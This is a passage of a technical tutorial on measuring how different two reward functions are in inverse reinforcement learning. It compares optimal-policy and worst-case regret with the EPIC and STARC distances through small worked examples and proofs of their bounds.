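Noisily optimal policies are another way to deal with ties. Each reward has exactly one Boltzmann policy for a given β, and equally good actions have equal probability under it. With β = 1, the commuter following her own Boltzmann policy takes the bus on 88% of mornings and gets an average reward of 7.73 per morning. Following the policy for the tied reward (8, 3, 8), she takes the bus about half the time and drives about half the time, which averages 5.50 under her own reward. The normalised regret is (7.73 − 5.50)/5, or about 0.45.

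In this variant, the scale of the rewards matters again. Dividing the commuter's reward by 100 makes the Boltzmann policy choose almost at random, and the regret between her original reward and the scaled-down one is 0.40. In the other direction, the regret is −0.40, because the larger reward produces the more reliable policy. The analyst therefore has to put both rewards on a common scale before applying the formula.

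If the data come from a noisily optimal policy, much of the ambiguity does not affect regret. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) includes a proof that all rewards that fit the same noisy behaviour agree on the difference in value between any two policies, if the transitions and discount stay fixed and the noise scale is known. The simplest such reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. For the commuter, these logarithms are −0.13 for the bus, −2.13 for the walk and −5.13 for the drive. The gaps between them are 2 and 3, as in her original reward.

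### Worst-case regret

Optimal-policy regret looks at two policies only. Skalse and colleagues define a stricter quantity that covers all of them:

worst-case regret under R1 = max [J1(πa) − J1(πb)] over all pairs with J2(πb) ≥ J2(πa),

divided by the return range under R1. One can picture an engineer who has policy πa and switches to πb because it earns at least as much under R2. Worst-case regret is the most that such a switch can cost under R1. The switch from π1 to π2 is one of those allowed, so worst-case regret is never smaller than optimal-policy regret.

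Worst-case regret can be much larger than optimal-policy regret. The two bus riders from the first section have zero optimal-policy regret in both directions. Their rewards for taking the bus, walking and driving are 8, 6 and 3 for the first rider and 8, 3 and 6 for the second. One possible switch is from taking the bus on 60% of mornings and walking on the rest to driving every day. Under the second rider's reward, both policies average 6, so the switch is allowed. Under the first rider's reward, the average falls from 7.2 to 3, which is 84% of the return range. No allowed switch causes a larger drop, so the worst-case regret is 0.84.

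Ties need no special treatment, because the definition already includes every pair of policies. If R2 is constant, any switch is allowed, and the worst-case regret is 1 for any R1 that is not constant. In a small environment, linear programming can find the worst pair, because returns are linear in how often a policy makes each move. Training two policies in a large environment does not find this pair.

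The stricter measure makes sense when nobody knows where optimisation will start or stop. Engineers often improve an existing policy without reaching the optimum, so a guarantee about two optimal policies doesn't apply to the policy they end up with. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. An 84% loss that arises only if someone gives up a good mixture of buses and walks for a car may be irrelevant to a person who just wants the best policy.

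### Scoring a learned reward by its policy

Gleave and colleagues use the term "rollout method" for judging a learned reward by the policy trained on it, and they trace the method to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. When the true reward is available, researchers usually report how much return the policy loses under it, often called the expected value difference. This is optimal-policy regret in one direction, with the true reward as R1 and the learned one as R2. The usual reason for measuring it, given by Metelli and colleagues, is that people often care more about the performance of the resulting policy than about the accuracy of the learned values.

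A recent version of this measure deals with someone who is still learning what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. A predictor sees her choices and produces a new estimate of her reward at every step. In the simplest case, with no states, the best-response distance after T steps is

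max over a of Σ [R*(a) − R*(aₜ)],

where R* is her true reward and aₜ is the best action under the estimate at step t. It is the expected value difference of each estimate, added up over the whole run and not normalised.

A predictor can easily keep this sum small without learning which genre the viewer would like second best. Suppose the viewer's average loss per step shrinks towards zero as she learns, and her total loss after T steps is at most f(T). If the predictor always assumes that she values only her latest choice, it repeats her mistakes one step late. Its best-response distance is then at most 1 + f(T), where the extra 1 covers its first guess.

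Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a limit for two more demanding measures (the difference between Boltzmann policies and the numerical difference between rewards). For any prediction algorithm, there is such a viewer for whom the total error on these measures grows in proportion to T. A viewer who finds her favourite genre and sticks to it gives little evidence about how much she values the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore place the best-response distance at the weak end of their range of measures. A low score on it, or on any expected value difference, shows that the predictor has found a good action but may show nothing more.

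### Why regret is not a distance

Suppose three people choose once between the bus, the walk and the drive, with these rewards:

R1 = (1, 0.9, 0), R2 = (0, 1, 0.95), R3 = (0, 0, 1).

The best choices are the bus under R1, the walk under R2 and the drive under R3. All three return ranges are 1, so the regrets are already normalised. Walking instead of taking the bus loses 0.1 under R1, and driving instead of walking loses 0.05 under R2. Driving instead of taking the bus loses 1 under R1, which is more than the sum of those two losses, 0.15, so regret violates the triangle inequality. Regret is also asymmetric, because taking the bus instead of walking loses 1 under R2, ten times the loss from walking instead of taking the bus under R1.

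Taking the mean or the maximum of the two directions makes regret symmetric, and these three rewards then satisfy the triangle inequality. Other rewards still break it. Add a fourth option, cycling, which all three people value at 0, and let

R1 = (1, 0.9, 0, 0), R2 = (0.9, 1, 0.9, 0), R3 = (0, 0.9, 1, 0).

The regret is 0.1 in both directions between R1 and R2 and between R2 and R3, but 1 in both directions between R1 and R3. Taking the mean or the maximum of the two directions leaves these values unchanged, so the triangle inequality still fails.

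The inequality fails because each regret depends on the value of only two policies. Driving is almost as good as walking under R2, and walking is almost as good as the bus under R1, but neither fact limits how bad driving is under R1. Worst-case regret reflects this possible loss. In the example with cycling, the bus and the drive have the same value under R2, so switching from one to the other is allowed. That switch loses the full return range under R1, so the worst-case regret between R1 and R2 is already 1.

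This matters for the clustering that Gleave and colleagues suggest, because many clustering methods build groups by linking neighbours. With a threshold of 0.1, such a method links R1 to R2 and R2 to R3, so it puts all three in one cluster, although a person with reward R1 would lose everything by following the policy for R3. If ties go in its favour, a constant reward has zero regret with every other reward and joins all of them into a single cluster.

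An analyst can avoid this by requiring low regret between every pair in a cluster. R2 can then join R1 or R3 but not both, and the choice between them is arbitrary. The benchmark shortcut from the previous section also fails. Even if regret is low between a learned reward and a proxy, and between the proxy and the true reward, this puts no limit on the regret between the learned reward and the true one.

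### Comparing whole sets of compatible rewards

Many rewards can fit the same data, so theorists have tried comparing whole sets of these rewards instead of arbitrary picks from them. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed policy is optimal. According to *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023), there was not yet an agreed way to measure the distance between two such sets.

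Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other. If two months of data lead to the same feasible set, the distance between them is zero, whichever reward an algorithm would have picked from that set for each month.

The value loss d(r, r̂) defined earlier can be used as the distance between individual rewards, but then only the half of the comparison that starts from the true feasible set can detect an error. The true set always contains the zero reward, under which no policy loses any value. Every reward r̂ in the estimated set is therefore at distance zero from some member of the true set, however bad the estimate is.

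In their main results, Metelli and colleagues instead use a numerical distance, the largest difference between two rewards at any state, action and time step. This distance can be large even when two problems are nearly identical. In one of their examples, the reward can depend only on the state, and two versions of an environment differ by a small amount ε in the probability that one action reaches a good state. The distance between the two feasible reward sets is at least 1, on a scale that ends at 2, however small ε is. The change in probability reverses which action is better, but choosing the worse action reduces the return by only about ε.

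Zhao and colleagues compare two rewards by the values they give to the same policy. For a policy π, their measure d^π averages the absolute difference between the two value functions over the states that π visits, at the time step where this average is largest. A stronger version takes the largest d^π over all policies. To compare two sets of rewards, they describe each compatible reward by a guess at the value of each state and a guess at how much value each action that the expert never takes would lose. They then compare the rewards that the same guesses produce in the two sets and report the largest difference.

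A learned reward can have a small d^π for a good policy and still be unsafe to optimise. If an algorithm infers 8, 6 and 20 for the commuter, the value of always taking the bus is exactly right, but the best policy under the inferred reward is to drive. Zhao and colleagues therefore also require that the learned reward never exceed the true one. When both conditions hold, the loss from optimising the learned reward is small. Their measure depends on scale and shaping, so it is better suited to comparing an inferred reward with a known target than to comparing two inferred rewards on arbitrary scales.

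In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) replace the yes-or-no question of whether a reward belongs to the feasible set with a number, J*(r) − J^E(r). This is the best possible return under a candidate reward r minus the return of the expert's policy under r. They do this partly because nobody can learn the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, at least without further assumptions. For experts who make mistakes, a reward is compatible if the number falls within a known range.

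In effect, this number is the regret of the observed behaviour under one inferred reward. If some policy is optimal under both R1 and R2, their optimal-policy regret can be positive only because of ties between optimal policies. This is always the case when both rewards perfectly explain the same optimal behaviour in the same environment. Optimal-policy regret is therefore informative mainly when the rewards come from different behaviour or when at least one of them fits imperfectly.

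Kim and colleagues extend the idea to several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how suboptimal he or she is. They keep only the rewards that respect all the limits, and measure the result by

Gap = max over compatible r of [J*(r) − J^true(r)],

where J^true(r) is the return of the truly optimal policy under r. A gap of zero means that this policy is optimal under every reward that remains. A set that contained only a constant reward would also have a gap of zero. Kim and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the declared limits never rule out any of the rewards they want to recover, which is hard to check when nobody knows those rewards.

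### Objections to regret, and a reply

The effort needed to measure regret depends on the environment. Comparing n rewards means finding n policies and evaluating each of them under all n rewards. This is quick in a small grid, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that running policies can take a lot of resources for humanoid robots or in computationally demanding physics simulators, and that it can be dangerous on real equipment.

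Training can also fail, and the measured regret then reflects errors in the optimiser as well as errors in the reward. Poor training on R1 lowers J1(π1) and makes the regret under R1 look too small, or even negative. Poor training on R2 can raise or lower it. Measuring regret in both directions provides a partial check. If the policy trained on R1 earns more under R2 than the policy trained on R2 does, the training on R2 has failed. The check misses cases where both policies are poor. In small environments, exact planning avoids the problem.

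The third objection is that regret is measured in only one environment, such as a city without a bus strike. Researchers have partly addressed this by retraining policies on learned rewards in altered environments, as Fu and colleagues did with AIRL, a method that learns rewards through adversarial training. But each altered environment requires more training, and researchers have to think of the right alterations in advance.

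The reply to all three objections is that lost return is what affects the user of a reward. If an engineer trains a delivery robot on an inferred reward, a large reward distance does not harm her customers as long as the robot still delivers on time. Optimiser error also matters to her, since a reward that ranks every policy correctly but is very hard to train on will still give her a bad robot. The researchers who developed reward distances accept much of this. Gleave and colleagues say a good distance should predict the results of policy training, and Skalse and colleagues define soundness and completeness in terms of regret.

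The reply is strongest when someone will run the policy in a known environment and it is clear whose reward counts. A biologist who infers rewards from two groups of mice may never train a policy on either, and in that case no one bears the loss that regret measures. She would be using regret to summarize how the two rewards differ, so she has to judge whether it does this better than a reward distance.

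## Worked cases in which the two measures disagree

Reward distance and regret can give opposite answers even in a world with one state and three actions. A world that small also simplifies the formulas. Shaping can only add a constant, and S'-redistribution changes nothing because every action leads back to the same state. If m is the mean reward over the actions, EPIC's four terms reduce to

C(R)(a) = R(a) + γm − m − γm = R(a) − m,

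so canonicalising a reward means subtracting its mean. DARD gives the same result, as does STARC's VAL with a policy that acts at random. The Pearson distance is then half the L2 STARC distance, and one number can stand for all three.

### Case 1: the same first choice, different second choices

Two diners choose among dishes A, B and C. Their rewards are R1 = (2, 1, 0) and R2 = (2, 0, 1). Both means are 1, so

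canonical R1 = (1, 0, −1), canonical R2 = (1, −1, 0)

ρ = (1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + (−1) × 0) / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

distance = √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5.

Both diners order A, so optimal-policy regret is 0 in both directions, but worst-case regret is much higher. Under R2, an even mix of A and B is worth 1, the same as C, so switching from the mix to C loses nothing. The same switch lowers the average under R1 from 1.5 to 0, which is 75% of the range.

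If the kitchen runs out of A, the first diner orders B and the second orders C. By following the second diner's choice, the first diner now loses 1 out of a range of 1, the most she could lose. The distance over the two remaining dishes is also 1, its maximum. The distance of 0.5 was therefore a useful warning of this loss, which the zero regret did not reveal.

The warning gets weaker as the reward for the favourite dish rises. With R1 = (10, 1, 0) and R2 = (10, 0, 1), the distance is only 0.09 and the worst-case regret is 19%. The diners disagree about B and C exactly as before, and losing A would have the same effect, but A now accounts for most of the variation in both rewards.

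As with the commuter, an observer can detect the disagreement only when the diners order something other than their favorite dish. If both diners are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the first orders A, B and C about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and the second orders them about 67%, 9% and 24% of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an error guarantee for an observer who estimates the rewards from such frequencies, provided he knows β and the sum of the rewards. The guarantee holds even while the person is still learning her own tastes.

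### Case 2: different choices, little lost

Now let R1 = (1, 0.99, 0) and R2 = (0.99, 1, 0). The first diner always orders A and the second always orders B, so a count of matching choices would find no agreement at all. Both means are 0.6633, and

canonical R1 = (0.3367, 0.3267, −0.6633), canonical R2 = (0.3267, 0.3367, −0.6633)

ρ = 0.65997 / 0.66007 = 0.99985

distance = √(0.00015/2) ≈ 0.009.

Each diner loses 0.01 out of a range of 1 by eating the other's favourite, so regret is 1% in both directions. Worst-case regret is about 2%. Distance and regret agree here. The count of matching choices is misleading because it doesn't measure how much reward is lost when the choices differ.

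Even a visible error in the inferred reward may not make the resulting behaviour worse. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) compares two rules for choosing which questions to ask a user, one based on entropy and the other on regret. In a driving task with ten rounds of questions and 200 repetitions, the entropy rule produced reward weights (the importance of each feature of the driving) closer to the user's own, but both rules led to equally good behaviour.

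### Case 3: nearly the same reward, opposite results

A music player has 10,001 songs. Under R1, 5,000 of them are worth 1 and the other 5,001 are worth 0. R2 is identical except that one of the zero songs is worth 2. With all songs weighted equally, the sums of squares and products around the means are about 2,500.25 for R1, 2,502.25 for R2 and 2,499.25 for the product of the two, so

ρ = 2,499.25 / √(2,500.25 × 2,502.25) ≈ 0.9992

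distance = √(0.0008/2) ≈ 0.02.

The best policy under R2 plays the odd song forever. That song is worth 0 under R1, so a listener with reward R1 loses 100% of her range and would do better with songs picked at random. The best policy under R1 can play any of the 5,000 tied songs, each worth 1 to a listener with reward R2. He could have had 2, so he loses 50% of his range.

Adding songs reduces the distance but does not change the regret. If about half the songs are worth 1, the distance is roughly 2/√N for N songs. It is 0.19 with 101 songs and would be 0.002 with a million. This is consistent with proofs that a small distance limits regret, because they include a constant that can be very large when there are so many actions.

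The distance also doesn't show whether the change to the odd song affects regret. If that song were worth −2 under R2, the distance would still be 0.02, but both rewards would have the same 5,000 best songs and regret would be zero. Both changes are tiny compared with the variation across the catalogue, but only the change to +2 creates a new best song, which an optimiser will find.

One remedy is to give more weight to the songs that an optimiser would play. If the odd song gets half the total weight, the distance rises to 0.77. But the analyst then has to find the best policy under R2, just as for regret. Another remedy is to use the L∞ norm, which depends only on the largest absolute value. On its scale from 0 to 2, the distance is almost exactly 2 when the odd song is worth +2. But the distance is still 0.80 when the song is worth −2, even though behaviour doesn't change.

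Analysts often estimate distances from a sample. About 90% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 songs misses the one song on which the rewards differ, and the estimated distance is then exactly zero. Gleave and colleagues built a similar reward, called Mirage, to test whether their distance could miss this kind of difference.

The odd song does more harm when the player optimises better. A Boltzmann-rational player with β = 1 that follows R2 plays the odd song about once in 2,500 choices, and the R1 listener loses about 0.03% of her range compared with a player that follows R1 equally noisily. With β = 10, the player chooses the odd song 81% of the time, and the loss is also about 81%. The distance of 0.02 is therefore a fair summary at β = 1 but badly misleading at β = 10.

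### Case 4: different payments for the same coin

The fourth case needs a second state because it depends on how an action turns out. A coin on a table shows heads or tails. At each step, a player can leave it alone, which gives a reward of 1, or flip it. Under R1, a flip gives a reward of 0 however the coin lands. Under R2, a flip gives +10 for heads and −10 for tails.

If the coin is fair, a flip is worth 0 on average under both rewards, so the rewards differ only by S'-redistribution. They rank all policies the same way, and both players leave the coin alone. Regret, including worst-case regret, is zero, and so is any STARC distance.

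EPIC takes no account of the odds. Suppose it weights all eight conceivable moves equally, including the impossible ones in which a coin left alone turns over, which also pay 1. Both rewards then average 0.5 from either state, so canonicalising again just subtracts 0.5:

canonical R1 = −0.5 for a flip, 0.5 for leaving

canonical R2 = 9.5 for heads, −10.5 for tails, 0.5 for leaving

ρ = 0.25 / (0.5 × 7.09) ≈ 0.07

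distance = √((1 − 0.07)/2) ≈ 0.68.

This is close to the 0.71 that EPIC gives two uncorrelated rewards.

If the coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, a flip is still worth 0 under R1, but under R2 it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The first player still leaves the coin, and the second now flips it every time. Each would lose 100% of the range by copying the other (1 out of 1 per step under R1, 7 out of 7 under R2). The STARC distance with VAL, halved to match EPIC's 0-to-1 scale, rises from 0 to 1, while EPIC stays at 0.68. The second player starts flipping when the chance of heads passes 55%, because a flip is then worth more than 1.

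An observer who watched only the fair coin could not have predicted this, because both players did the same thing. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action does not help him, although Skalse and colleagues note in their work on partial identifiability that this removes S'-redistribution. A flip of the fair coin is then worth 0 to both players. If the observer keeps that value after the coin changes, he is right about the first player and wrong by 8 about the second.

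EPIC's 0.68 can therefore be defended as a warning that the rewards could disagree with other coins. Skalse and colleagues give a pair of rewards for which this defence fails. Both rewards are zero except for one action in one state. The first reward gives this action 1 if it leads to state s₁ and a small positive amount ε if it leads to s₂, and the second swaps these values. If these are the only two states, the action has a positive expected reward whatever the odds of reaching each one, so both rewards favour policies that take it often, and changing the odds cannot make them disagree. With two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and equal weights, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is still 0.70.

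EPIC distance can also be small when regret is large. Suppose both players get +10 for heads and −10 for tails from a fair coin, but for leaving the coin alone the first player gets +1 and the second gets −1. The first leaves the coin, the second flips it, and each would lose 100% of the range by copying the other. The large rewards for heads and tails dominate both reward functions, so the EPIC distance between them is only 0.07. Raising those rewards to ±100 reduces it to 0.007. Skalse and colleagues use a general version of this construction to show that EPIC distance can be close to zero when regret is as high as possible. VAL averages out the heads and tails rewards before the comparison, so the halved STARC distance is 1.

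### Two pairs of gridworld rewards

Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC with rewards for an agent that moves around a 3 × 3 grid. They use a discount of 0.99 and compute the distances exactly, weighting every state and action equally.

The first pair of rewards is Sparse and Dense. Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so the EPIC distance between them is 0 and both have the same optimal policies on any floor, even though they look different when drawn on the grid.

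The two rewards may still affect learning differently. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that shaping often speeds up learning and changes which policies a program tends to reach after a fixed number of training steps. An engineer who stops training early could therefore get a better robot from one reward than from the other, even though the distance and the regret between optimal policies are both zero.

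The second pair, Path and Cliff, has an EPIC distance of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. For comparison, Penalty, another reward in the grid, is between 0.66 and 1 away from every other reward. If every move goes where the agent intends, Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy, so someone who compared only the trained agents could wrongly conclude that the rewards are equivalent.

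If the floor is slippery, the best route under Cliff moves from the middle row to the top row. The detour adds a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of slipping into squares that carry a penalty of 4. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting and what happens after a fall, the detour is better once the chance of falling exceeds one in four. As in Case 1, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour only while the top-ranked option stays available and safe.

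### Sorting the cases

In the table below, a distance under 0.1 is small and regret under 10% is low. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but moving them a little would change few entries. The first number in each bracket is the distance, halved for STARC, and the second is optimal-policy regret.

Skalse and Abate note that two rewards with the same policy ordering always have the same optimal policies, so the top right cell would be empty if "the same reward" meant exactly the same policy ordering. Case 3 is in that cell because its distance is small but not zero. The coin with shared payments is also there because EPIC does not remove S'-redistribution.

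| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| Small distance | Case 2 (0.009; 1%). Sparse and Dense (0; 0). Case 4 with a fair coin, by STARC (0; 0). Either measure alone leads to the right conclusion, that the rewards are nearly interchangeable. | Case 3 (0.02; 100% and 50%). The coin with shared payments, by EPIC (0.07; 100%). Someone with only the distance would swap the rewards and could lose everything. Someone with only regret would miss how much the rewards have in common. |
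| Large distance | Case 1 (0.5; 0). Path and Cliff on a dry floor (0.27; 0). Case 4 with a fair coin, by EPIC (0.68; 0). Someone with only regret would call the rewards equivalent. Someone with only the distance would expect different behaviour and see none. | Case 1 without dish A (1; 100%). Case 4 with a biased coin (0.68 by EPIC, 1 by STARC; 100%). Either measure alone leads to the right conclusion, that the rewards conflict. |

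## What has been proved about distance and regret in one environment

In the music-player example, a reward distance of 0.02 came with a regret of 100%. Researchers have proved for both EPIC and STARC that regret is at most the distance multiplied by a constant, but that constant may be large. For STARC, they have also proved that low regret of a certain kind implies a small distance.

### EPIC's regret bound

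Gleave and colleagues proved their bound for environments with finitely many states and actions. Let π1 and π2 be optimal policies for R1 and R2, and let d be the EPIC distance between the two rewards. Then

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16 K ‖R1‖₂ d / (1 − γ),

where ‖R1‖₂ is the root mean square of R1 over the coverage distribution. Swapping R1 and R2 gives the bound on regret in the other direction.

K measures how closely the coverage distribution matches the two optimal policies' behavior. It is the smallest number such that, at every time step, each policy's probability of making any given move is at most K times the move's probability under the coverage distribution. Uniform coverage gives each of the commuter's 27 conceivable moves a probability of 1/27. Her best policy results in an on-time bus ride with probability 0.8, so if both optimal policies take the bus, K is 0.8 × 27 = 21.6. If one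 of them walks, K is 27. Under uniform coverage, K is never more than |S|²|A|, the number of conceivable moves.

The proof has three steps. In the first two, J1 and J2 are returns under the standardised rewards, meaning the canonical rewards divided by their norms.

1. EPIC distance is half the L2 distance between the standardised rewards. An average absolute difference is never larger than a root mean square difference, so the standardised rewards differ by at most 2d per move on average under the coverage distribution.
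2. Neither optimal policy makes any move more than K times as often as the coverage distribution draws it. Along either policy's path, the rewards therefore differ by at most 2Kd per step on average, and the returns by at most e = 2Kd/(1 − γ). Since π2 is optimal for R2, J1(π1) ≤ J2(π1) + e ≤ J2(π2) + e ≤ J1(π2) + 2e. The loss is at most 2e, or 4Kd/(1 − γ).
3. Going back to the original scale means multiplying by the norm of the canonical reward. EPIC's formula has four terms, none with a norm above ‖R1‖₂, so this norm is at most 4‖R1‖₂. The 4 from the previous step becomes 16.

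The bound is very loose. With K = 10, ‖R1‖₂ = 1, γ = 0.95 and d = 0.1, it allows a loss of 16 × 10 × 1 × 20 × 0.1 = 320. But no policy that satisfies the condition on K can earn more than √10, or about 3.16, per step. A policy earns that much only if it spends all its time on a tenth of the coverage distribution where the reward is √10, and the reward is zero everywhere else. Returns therefore lie between about −63 and 63, so the loss cannot exceed about 126. By the same reasoning, the bound is uninformative whenever d is above 1/(8√K), which is about 0.04 for K = 10.

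For the two bus riders who disagree about walking and driving, the EPIC distance under uniform coverage is 0.21. Under the bound, the first rider could lose up to about 1,680 by following the second rider's best policy. She loses nothing, and the gap between her best and worst policies is only 26.3. The bound is loose partly because the last step of the proof uses an upper limit of 9.3 for the norm of her canonical reward, which is 1.9.

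The proof also assumes that the coverage distribution matches the one used in EPIC's canonicalisation. Skalse and colleagues warn that some of the theoretical results no longer hold if the two distributions differ.

The commuter's world is a counterexample. Let coverage include only her ten possible moves, let R2 be the negative of her reward R1, and then add a bonus M to both rewards for every impossible move that starts at home. Canonicalisation averages over the impossible moves, so M enters the canonical value of every possible move. As M grows, the two canonical rewards become almost perfectly correlated and the distance approaches zero. The best policy under R2 is still to drive, and its regret is the full 26.3, so the inequality fails. This limits Gleave and colleagues' advice that leaving impossible moves out of the coverage distribution gives a smaller K and a tighter bound.

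In continuous spaces, K may not exist. A robot arm's best policy might always stop at one exact angle, which a continuous coverage distribution draws with probability zero. The reward at that angle could then change by any amount without affecting the distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming rewards are Lipschitz, meaning they cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the state or action changes. They replace K with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be shifted to turn the coverage distribution into the policy's distribution of moves. Regret still goes to zero as the EPIC distance does.

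Kim, Yoo and Woo (*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, 2024) use this continuous version to design a training method. They start from recordings of two experts who weigh two goals differently, such as speed and energy efficiency, and want policies for the preferences in between. They infer a reward from each expert, then train new rewards to lie at chosen EPIC distances from both, keeping the sum of the two distances as small as the triangle inequality allows. Their regret bound has a factor of 32 instead of 16, and they derive it by treating the true reward as a weighted sum of the two inferred ones. The bound's looseness matters less here than in a safety guarantee, because shrinking the distances lowers the bound whatever the constant.

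### Soundness and completeness

EPIC's bound covers two optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every pair of policies, with the loss expressed as a share of the return range. They call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R1 and R2 and all policies πa and πb with J2(πb) ≥ J2(πa),

J1(πa) − J1(πb) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

They call it complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R1 and R2, at least one such pair of policies satisfies

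J1(πa) − J1(πb) ≥ L · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2).

Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero when each reward gives every policy the same return. The constants can depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

If a reward distance d is sound, a small d ensures low worst-case regret W, and if it is also complete, low W ensures a small d. Together, the two definitions require L · d ≤ W ≤ U · d for positive constants L and U. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric is both sound and complete when the environment has finitely many states and actions and the agent can reach every state. A STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards have the same policy ordering.

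The soundness proof resembles EPIC's until the last step, where Skalse and colleagues replace the norm of the canonical reward with a multiple of the return range. They can do this because the return range is also a norm on canonical rewards, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other.

Their argument usually shows only that a constant exists, but for one STARC metric it gives an explicit number. If an analyst divides each canonical reward by its return range and then takes the largest absolute difference, the proof yields

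W ≤ 2d / (1 − γ).

For the two bus riders, with VAL and a random policy, d is 3/26.3 = 0.114, so the bound is 2.28. This bound is uninformative because worst-case regret never exceeds 1. The riders' actual worst-case regret is 0.84. EPIC's bound for the same pair was about 64 times the return range, although it covered only the two optimal policies.

Any two sound and complete pseudometrics agree up to constant factors. Suppose d₁ has constants L₁ and U₁, and d₂ has L₂ and U₂. Then the worst-case regret W satisfies L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. By the same argument, d₂ is at most U₁/L₂ times d₁. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics.

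That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The theorem establishes only that if one distance goes to zero, the other does too. Two distances can stay within a factor of 1,000 of each other and still differ on which of two learned rewards is closer to a third. This isn't enough for a researcher who has to rank a dozen reward models, and Skalse and colleagues leave open which STARC metric works best in practice.

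The inequalities also limit how much worst-case regret can differ between the two rewards. Optimal-policy regret, by contrast, may be tiny under one reward and total under the other. Worst-case regret is at most U · d under R1 and at least L · d under R2, so the two differ by a factor of at most U/L. This bound does not cover rewards that give every policy the same return.

### Regret as an angle between two rewards

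Skalse and colleagues explain geometrically why the bounds hold in both directions. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted move frequencies, and these points form a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in more dimensions. A reward function is an arrow in the same space, pointing in the direction in which the return rises fastest. Only the part of the arrow parallel to the polytope affects the choice of policy. The rest consists of shaping and S'-redistribution.

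When a diner chooses among three dishes, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". The distance used in the worked cases is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between two projected rewards. The table compares several rewards with R1 = (2, 1, 0).

| R2 | Angle | Distance | Worst-case regret under R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.9, 0) | 3.3° | 0.03 | 5% |
| (2, 2, 0) | 30° | 0.26 | 50% |
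| (2, 0, 1) | 60° | 0.50 | 75% |
| (1, 0, 1) | 90° | 0.71 | 100% |
| (0, 1, 2) | 180° | 1.00 | 100% |

When R2 is (2, 2, 0), dishes A and B are tied, so switching from A to B leaves R2 unchanged but lowers R1 by half its range. When R2 is (1, 0, 1), A and C are tied, and switching from A to C lowers R1 by its whole range. Worst-case regret cannot rise beyond this point, but the distance keeps growing as R2 moves toward the opposite of R1, so only the distance distinguishes an unrelated reward from an opposite one.

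For every pair of non-constant rewards over three dishes, worst-case regret is between 1 and 4/√3 (about 2.31) times the distance. These are the best possible values of L and U for this small environment, so the distance is a good guide to worst-case regret there.

In larger environments, the lower bound comes from the same kind of tie. All policies with the same return under R2 lie on a slice through the polytope at right angles to R2's arrow. If the arrows for R1 and R2 point in different directions, some move along the slice lowers the return under R1 without changing the return under R2. The loss under R1 is proportional to the length of the move and the sine of the angle between them. The polytope contains a ball of some fixed diameter, so a move of at least that length is always possible. The rest of the proof shows that a large STARC distance implies a large angle between the arrows.

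A canonicalisation function may distort angles, so the angle between canonical rewards can differ from the angle between projected ones. Under VAL, the two bus riders' rewards are 73° apart if the fixed policy is random and 46° apart if the policy is to take the bus every day. The constants L and U have to allow for such distortions. Minimal canonicalisation with an unweighted L2 norm avoids them because it is an orthogonal projection.

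### Why EPIC is neither sound nor complete

Skalse and colleagues extended EPIC's bound from optimal policies to all pairs of policies, but also proved that EPIC is not sound. Both results can hold because they normalise the loss in return differently. EPIC's bound is relative to ‖R1‖₂, the typical size of the reward, while soundness requires a bound relative to the return range, the largest difference in return between any two policies.

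In the coin example with shared payments, the EPIC distance between the two players' rewards approaches zero as the payments for heads and tails rise, but each player still loses the whole range of possible returns by copying the other's policy. So no constant U can guarantee that regret is at most U times the EPIC distance.

This example does not contradict EPIC's own bound. With payments of ±10, the norm of the first player's reward is 7.1 and the distance is 0.07, so their product is 0.5. With payments of ±100, the norm is 70.7, but the product is still 0.5 because the distance shrinks as fast as the norm grows. The bound therefore allows the same loss in both cases.

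Skalse and colleagues argue for measuring loss against the return range because an absolute loss has no meaning without a scale, and losing nearly everything the agent could influence is a large loss even if the rewards are much larger. This argument is strong when the rewards are inferred, because their scale is arbitrary. However, Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that does not depend on the environment, as the return range does. The norm can be computed without knowing how the environment works.

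Skalse and colleagues proved that no distance with EPIC's design is sound if it removes only shaping and scale. The failure can also occur without randomness. If two opposite rewards for the commuter both include an enormous bonus for walking and arriving late, which never happens, the bonus dominates both canonical rewards. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is then close to zero, although the best policy under each is the worst under the other.

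EPIC is not complete either. The two rewards in the previous section that give 1 and 0.1 in opposite orders have an EPIC distance of 0.70, but their worst-case regret is zero because they rank all policies identically, so no positive L satisfies the definition of completeness. DARD fails in the same way for two rewards that differ only on impossible moves in the fixed cycle of three states.

### A lower bound in one environment but not in all

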